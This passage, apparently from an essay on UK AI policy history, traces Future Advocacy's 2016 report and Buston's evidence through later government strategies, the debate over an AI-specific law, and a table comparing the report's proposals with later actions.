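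Officials also plan for several futures at once, which is close to what Cotton-Barratt recommended. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* updates scenarios that its staff first wrote in 2023 and describes their wide use across government. But scenarios and tests don't place any obligations on companies, and ministers would need a law to do that.

### A plan, a law or neither

Future Advocacy's report may not have asked for a national AI strategy. Buston later quoted its call for a much narrower strategy, to deal with job losses. By November 2017 Buston was certainly asking central government to do more. When Richard Susskind proposed a minister for AI, perhaps in the Cabinet Office, Buston supported the idea. He told the Lords that MPs had mentioned AI only 19 times in the Commons in the previous year, which was a record.

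By then the government had begun to act. In January 2017 an industrial strategy green paper named AI as a major opportunity, and in March ministers announced an independent review of how to expand the industry. The reviewers were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the AI company BenevolentTech. Their proposals appeared on 15 October (UK Government, 2017). Buston thought the review was excellent on the opportunities, but said that neither the government nor any other party had done enough about the downsides.

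The Lords committee's 2018 report suggested five principles for a shared ethical code and advised against an AI-specific law for now. It said existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors and should get the money and powers to do so. In its reply, the UK Government agreed that public trust was critical to its plans for AI. David Edgerton had warned the committee about such language, saying that talking about ethics can be "a way of not talking about them economically and politically".

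The UK Government published a full strategy, the ten-year *National AI Strategy*, in 2021, five years after Future Advocacy's report. It assumed that countries would compete for people, data, computing power and finance, that AI would become mainstream in much of the economy and that regulation would have to keep pace. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the investor Matt Clifford, followed in 2025 with 50 recommendations, mainly on computing power, data, skills and adoption. Both documents focus more on the first half of Buston's slogan, maximising the opportunities, than on the second.

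Susskind called for central direction, arguing that AI affects nearly every department and that nobody in government was looking across all of them. Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of the two main parties, went further in the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose*, predicting that AI would reshape society so radically that Britain would need "a more strategic state".

Edgerton noted that British governments had been enthusiastic about particular technologies before, and thought the country would have been better off without Concorde or its advanced gas-cooled nuclear reactors. He had once examined the claim that Britain was uniquely strong in biosciences and found little support for it. He guessed that the same might be true of AI, and added that a country can use technology it didn't invent. McOwan thought Britain was strong in machine learning, but said that companies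 such as DeepMind kept hiring the lecturers. A plan to build on national strengths could therefore end up subsidising a few very large firms.

A government can have a national AI strategy without passing a law on AI. Jennings told MPs in 2016 that they should regulate uses of AI rather than its underlying methods, because a driverless car and a phone that recognises speech carry very different dangers. Wolfgang Wahlster, who ran Germany's national AI research centre, told the Lords that general regulation made no sense. Buckingham feared that too much red tape at the wrong time would stop development.

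This case was strong when AI meant a collection of narrow tools, but it is weaker now that one model can give medical advice, draft a contract and write software. The health regulator can examine the medical advice, but no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. That gap would justify a law for the developers of the most powerful models, though it doesn't obviously justify new rules for every business that uses one.

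Labour said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for those developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) cites a different bill, proposed by the Trades Union Congress, on AI and employment rights. Lord Holmes, who sat on the committee that questioned Buston in 2017, told peers on 4 June 2026 that Britain needed a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" bill immediately, as Hansard (2026) records. Britain still had no general AI law at that point and relied mostly on existing regulators.

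Some of this resembles what Future Advocacy wanted, but that does not show that the report caused the policy. There is better evidence of influence for the Royal Society, whose *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017) says that the Society contributed to the Hall and Pesenti review and lists recommendations that the two had in common. Nothing similar has turned up for *An Intelligent Future?*. Only the first proposal in the table is known to come from the report, and the others come from Buston's evidence in 2017.

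| Proposal | Later action | Source linking the action to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Research into which jobs are most at risk, then a strategy for job losses | A Future of Work Unit now monitors AI's effect on jobs | None found |
| Consent to the use of data for specific purposes and periods | No general scheme; the 2025 Act relaxed the rules on automated decisions and kept safeguards | None found |
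| Heavy government investment in AI | AI featured in the 2017 industrial strategy and the 2025 action plan | None found |
| A minister for AI (Susskind's idea, which Buston supported) | The government has an AI minister, in the science and technology department | None found |
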